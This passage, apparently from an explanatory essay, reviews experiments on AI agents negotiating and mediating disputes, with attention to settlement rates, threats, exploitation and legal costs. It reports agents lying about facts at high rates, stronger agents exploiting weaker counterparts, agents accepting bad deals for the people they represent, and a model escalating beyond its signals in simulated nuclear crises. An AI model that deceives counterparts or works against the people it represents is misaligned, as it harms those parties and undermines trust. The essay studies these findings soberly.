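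Someone who receives a demand letter can't work out from the number of lawsuits how likely the sender is to sue, because nobody counts the letters. Suppose that before AI, one in 50 people who sent a letter without a lawyer went on to sue. Lawsuits involving self-represented people have grown by 79%. If letters had grown by the same amount, one in 50 senders would still sue. If letters had grown tenfold, only about one in 280 would, and recipients would have more reason to ignore each letter even while facing more lawsuits in total.

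## Do AI negotiators escalate disputes or exploit weaker opponents?

Court records show how many people sue, but almost nothing about the negotiations that failed beforehand. Researchers can observe negotiations in experiments where two AI agents, or an agent and a person, bargain over something whose value the researchers know. Most of these experiments are about sales, where each side loses only what it would have gained from the deal if talks fail. When a dispute fails to settle, one side still has a grievance and must choose between giving up and suing.

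People also walk away from disputes more often than from sales negotiations. In *KODIS* (2025), a collection of role-played disputes, volunteers played a buyer and a seller arguing over a basketball jersey. The buyer thinks the wrong jersey arrived and wants a refund, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. About 18% of these conversations ended with one side walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of deal-making talks. People walked away even though it cost them a cash bonus. In the talks that failed, buyers tended to start out angry, sellers responded angrily, and buyers grew angrier.

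In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), AI agents bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but an agent that nearly always closes a sale may still be bad at settling disputes.

### Two agents argue over a jersey

In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) gave the jersey dispute to four language models. Each model argued both sides in 250 conversations, with personalities matched to those of the human volunteers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away in 53% of its disputes.

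All four models expressed more anger than people did, and Claude expressed the most. That doesn't fit the human pattern, in which answering anger with anger is associated with failed talks. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But two people who each hand a dispute to an agent probably won't know how often their agents break off talks.

Walking away from negotiations more often could be expensive. Suppose suing costs $200, defending costs $3,000, and every walk-away leads to a lawsuit. Agents that walked away from 53% of their disputes would waste an average of $1,696 per dispute, while people who walked away from 18% would waste $576.

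### One hard bargainer is enough

In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play the parties and a mediator in 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator proposed a solution, the parties discussed it for up to five rounds, and a case counted as settled only if everyone accepted the final proposal. The researchers then told one party, or all of them, to follow a particular style. In the competing style, a party puts its own interests first and tries to dominate the others.

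| Instruction to the parties | Settled, one party instructed | Settled, all instructed | Litigation risk, all instructed (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 24.0 |
| Collaborate | 93% | 99% | 19.0 |
| Compromise | 95% | 99% | 19.3 |
| Accommodate | 88% | 97% | 16.8 |
| Avoid conflict | 54% | 37% | 25.5 |
| Compete | 29% | 11% | 64.0 |

Adding one competing party cut the settlement rate by 53 percentage points, and making every party compete cut it by another 18. In the escalation game, a flexible side gives way to a committed one and the case settles. Here the case usually didn't settle, perhaps because the competing party itself kept rejecting the mediator's proposals.

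The parties who avoided conflict settled only 37% of the time, but their litigation risk was hardly higher than when nobody had instructions. Many real grievances also end with neither a settlement nor a lawsuit. When Chen and colleagues added misconduct, such as deception, to the case descriptions, only 36% of disputes settled, compared with 68% when they added an outside cause, such as a natural disaster.

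A language model also scored the litigation risk, though its scores agreed fairly well with those of legal experts. The bigger weakness is that the agents lost nothing by refusing a proposal. A real party that rejected every offer would soon face legal bills, so 11% is probably too low for real disputes. Still, a user who tells an agent to get as much money as possible may unintentionally give it something close to the competing instruction.

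### How agents answer threats

Few experiments test threats directly. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* uses 101 scenarios written with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

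In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, perhaps because their training text contains few threats that nobody cares about. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to get more varied and sensible answers, so their later figures don't measure how often an ordinary agent would pay. The models were also older versions of GPT. Still, either habit would be expensive in a legal dispute. An agent that never gave in would refuse valid claims until the claimant sued, and one that gave in to pointless threats would probably pay weak claims too.

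The experiment mainly tested surrogate goals, using the sender's threat to burn its own money as the substitute threat. Simply telling the model to treat both threats alike worked poorly, but splitting the job into three separate requests worked much better. The first checks whether a message contains a substitute threat, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third answers the rewritten version. The last request never includes the substitute, so the model can't be more willing to resist it than an ordinary threat. Training a model on examples matched the original responses about as well as the three requests did, but sometimes changed the model's behavior elsewhere.

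*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides the best test of whether agents carry out their threats, though it simulates nuclear crises between language models rather than legal disputes. When Claude played against itself, each side had more reason to believe the other's threats than in any other pairing. The games still reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and a decisive end by the seventh, among the fastest in the tournament. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low stakes, but at high stakes it often went further than it had signaled.

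This supports the warning from the escalation game that two credible threats can collide. But it is weak evidence about lawsuits, because a model playing a nuclear power has no court to turn to and may imitate fiction or military history.

### How good agents are at bargaining

The most realistic tests of skill use cases from business school. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) collected 167 negotiations involving students in an MBA negotiation course and more than 25,000 between AI agents. In one exercise, two students negotiated a job offer with several terms, so both could gain by trading something they cared little about for something they cared about a lot. The 23 student pairs averaged 0.874 for the total gain they created, while GPT-5 playing both sides scored 0.960. GPT-5 also matched or beat students when it negotiated against them, even students who had been coached on that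 type of case.

Some other models did worse than the students in the job exercise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800, rising to 0.903 when software made it track the other side's interests and plan each round. Lie rates also varied, from about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and above 30% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the single digits or low teens for xAI's models. US ethics rules let lawyers bluff about how little a client would accept, but not lie about important facts. An agent that invents a witness or a repair bill could get its owner into trouble.

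In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), AI agents could mostly work out what the other side wanted, but they seldom used this knowledge to trade one concession for another over several turns. Opening offers influenced the outcome more, so a good result doesn't prove that an agent used good strategy. If opening offers also have more influence in legal disputes, a claimant's agent could gain from starting with a very high demand, even when both agents know roughly what the claim is worth.

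Instructions also matter. In Liang and Xu's experiment, how patient the agents were told to be accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they split the gain. An owner can easily change this instruction, and it needn't match her real situation. A claimant who needs money soon could have her agent bargain as if she could wait for years, and the insurer's agent could do the same. Agents in the experiment already took almost three rounds on average to agree, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and lost 21% to 34% of the possible gain by waiting.

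### What a stronger agent takes from a weaker one

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, is the largest study of unequal agents. It covers more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties or chose shared projects to fund. More capable agents raised the total gain and also took more of it from weaker opponents. The gaps between today's leading models are already large enough to shift play from fair to exploitative. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help it.

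The side with the weaker agent can end up with less even when the total gain grows. Suppose two equally capable agents split a $1,000 gain evenly. If one side switches to a better model, the total might rise to $1,200, but the better agent might take 65% of it, leaving the other side with $420 instead of $500.

A legal dispute about money is worse for the weaker side because settling creates no gain beyond the saved legal costs, so a more capable agent mostly changes who gets the money. Zhang and colleagues found that treaty bargaining held up best when agents were unequal. But a Princeton thesis from the same project, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), lists diplomatic accords among the games with the strongest signs of exploitation, along with dividing items. The paper and the thesis agree about exploitation in dividing items, which is closer to a dispute over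 a sum of money.

Agents have also traded real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a classified marketplace like Craigslist, with AI agents on both sides of every deal. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports. Compared with agents using the smaller Haiku model, agents using the stronger Opus model earned $2.68 more per item as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, and the people with weaker agents didn't notice they were getting worse deals.

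In a lawsuit, the settlement range limits how much a better negotiator can gain. On the strong claim, a much better agent for the recipient could push the payment from the midpoint of the range to the bottom. If suing costs $200, the claimant would lose $1,600 this way when defending costs $3,000, but only $200 when defending also costs $200. Cheaper lawsuits therefore protect people with weaker agents, as long as those agents have the correct range.

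Some AI negotiators do neither, and instead accept bad deals for the people they represent. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents buying and selling for consumers and merchants got widely different deals, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. In a dispute, a similar mistake might be paying $8,000 to settle a claim that would otherwise cost $7,000 on average. The person represented can reject a bad settlement unless the agent has authority to accept it.

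Specialized training may matter more than general ability. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, that learned by trial and error to bargain for more money. It captured more than twice as much of the gain as GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting, and did well against stronger opponents it hadn't met in training. This supports Eidenmüller's prediction that large companies will benefit from specialized negotiating tools, although a tenant could rent such an agent too.

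### An agent that nobody uses

A new AI agent can change the outcome even if neither side chooses it. In *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) simulated more than 50,000 situations in which two players choose AI agents to bargain, trade or persuade for them. A regulator first sets the rules, such as whether the agents may exchange messages and how many rounds they get.

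In one example, the regulator wants the fairest outcome and picks rules under which Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a new agent. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules with a score of 0.990. Nobody uses the new agent under these rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

In many of the simulated cases, making a new agent available helped one player and hurt the other, even though neither player used it in about a third of those cases. When the old rules were kept, the regulator's measure of success got worse about 40% of the time.

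The effect resembles one in Gans's model, where a forecast that nobody buys can still lower a settlement. In a legal dispute, a court or platform acting as the regulator might ban free-form messages because one side has a very persuasive agent, and the ban could leave that side better off than before. However, Shapira and colleagues assume that the regulator can calculate how every set of rules would turn out, which no real court can do. The simulations show that this kind of manipulation is possible, but they are not evidence that anyone has tried it.

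### People who bargain with machines

Some experiments have people and AI play the same game separately rather than against each other. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded colored chips in groups of three, and AI agents played the same games among themselves. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and language models 62%. The language models made cautious offers that left the other players a good profit, and those players usually accepted. People made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often.

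A simpler program that calculated each offer's odds of success did best overall, getting 74% to 80% of the possible gain. It made large demands, which were often rejected. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, so their caution may not reflect how newer models behave.

In the Osaka experiment reported in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants divided 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. The first player made an offer, the second could accept or make a counteroffer, and the first could then make a final offer. Each delay cut the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%. If the players never agreed, both got nothing.

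Game theory predicts a harsh result, in which the first player opens by offering 16 of the 100 points and the second accepts. At the last stage, the first player could keep nearly all 100 points, worth 36 to them after two delays. At the second stage, the second player would therefore have to offer 60 points, which are also worth 36 to the first player after one delay. The second player would keep 40, worth 16 to them after one delay, so an opening offer of 16 is enough.

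In one bargaining experiment, people offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to the AI, GPT-5.4. The AI opened with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, so it left most of its bargaining advantage unused. But it had received only the rules, and a firm could easily tell it to take more.

| | Person against person | Person against AI | Person against AI, which may earn money for someone else |
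|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a person | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Share of offers below 50 that people accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Games without any agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

The third group knew that their payment might depend on what an AI earned in someone else's game. They were no more generous when making offers, but they almost never rejected a low one. Rejecting it might have cost another participant money. This setup may be closer to real life than one where the AI's points go to nobody, since a negotiating agent usually represents somebody. If people react the same way to a company, an insurer's agent could gain by reminding claimants that other policyholders pay for settlements.

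People resisted low offers from a machine no more than low offers from a person. This is more encouraging for firms than the debt collection study, in which late borrowers broke more promises to an AI caller. Fu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Shen and Jin in which people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds, who may be the least able to check whether an insurer's first offer is fair.

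### AI as a go-between

AI can also mediate between the two sides. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, used the jersey dispute again, with 164 people as sellers and GPT-4o as the buyer. Some disputes had no mediator, some had a volunteer with no mediation experience, and some had an AI mediator that used GPT-5.

| | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away |
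|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be chance. With so few disputes, the results are compatible with an AI mediator reducing walk-aways by 25 percentage points or increasing them by 11, compared with no mediator. The walk-away rates are also much higher than the 18% in *KODIS*, partly because Hale and Gratch chose an AI buyer to create the kind of conflict that needs a mediator.

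The AI mediator calmed people down. The score for negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before it spoke to 0.18 afterward, while the volunteer mediators had no significant effect. The AI also suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the volunteers. For example, it suggested that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the return shipping. When the two sides had different priorities, the AI seemed to help them find better deals than the volunteers did, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Professional mediators might have done better than the volunteers.

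A more successful approach brings in the AI after the two sides have agreed. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. When a pair in the treatment group reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it.

Fixing the price first gives people a reason to be honest. While the price is open, a buyer with an urgent product launch hides her deadline because the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the price is fixed, she can reveal it without losing anything, and she may find that the seller wants a quick sale too.

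Both people accepted the revision in 65 of the 75 pairs, or 87%. Satisfaction with the final deal averaged 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 among pairs who kept their original deals. Earlier negotiation software did much worse. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with room to improve ended up with a better deal, partly because they had to reopen talks with each other.

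The AI kept the same price in 73 of the 75 pairs. It mostly added terms about payment dates, how to transfer the domain and who would pay the fees. These terms are easy to accept, so the 87% may overstate how much the AI improved the deals. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed.

The method could still help in legal settlements, which often involve more than money. A landlord and tenant who agree on $4,000 might both prefer a deal that includes installments and a neutral reference. But the AI is used only after the two sides settle, so it can't keep a deadlocked dispute out of court.

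### Adding a court to the experiment

None of these negotiations could end in a judgment. In the jersey dispute, anyone who walked away lost a bonus, however strong their argument was. A claimant with a weak claim should behave quite differently from one with a strong claim, and both should behave differently when suing costs $5,000 instead of $200. An experiment that gives everyone the same penalty for walking away can't show whether agents take the strength of a claim or the cost of suing into account.

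The stakes were also small or imaginary. Yang and Nyarko's participants could earn $6 at most, and AI agents bargaining with each other usually did so only for a score. Even in Anthropic's marketplace, the average deal was worth about $22. People may supervise an agent more closely when it is negotiating over a month's rent.

Unlike insurers and debt buyers, most participants also had no reason to protect a reputation. *KODIS* had strangers argue once, and the Osaka experiment changed partners every round. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) instead examines repeated negotiations among several AI agents, one of which may secretly be working against the others. Agents that could tell whom to trust still did not take full advantage of that knowledge. If that carries over to disputes, an insurer's reputation for always fighting may have less effect on a claimant's agent than on an experienced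 lawyer.

Researchers could add a court cheaply by shrinking the $10,000 dispute to $10. Each pair of agents would bargain for their owners, and if the talks failed, the claimant's owner could pay 20 cents to sue. The recipient's owner would then pay $3 to defend, and a random draw would decide the case, with a 40% chance of winning for some claimants and 5% for others. The same pairs could meet several times, so that refusals and lawsuits would affect later talks. In some games, suing would cost $5 instead, and a well-informed recipient should then pay neither kind of claimant anything. If agents paid anyway, they would be responding to the letter, not to the prospect of a lawsuit.
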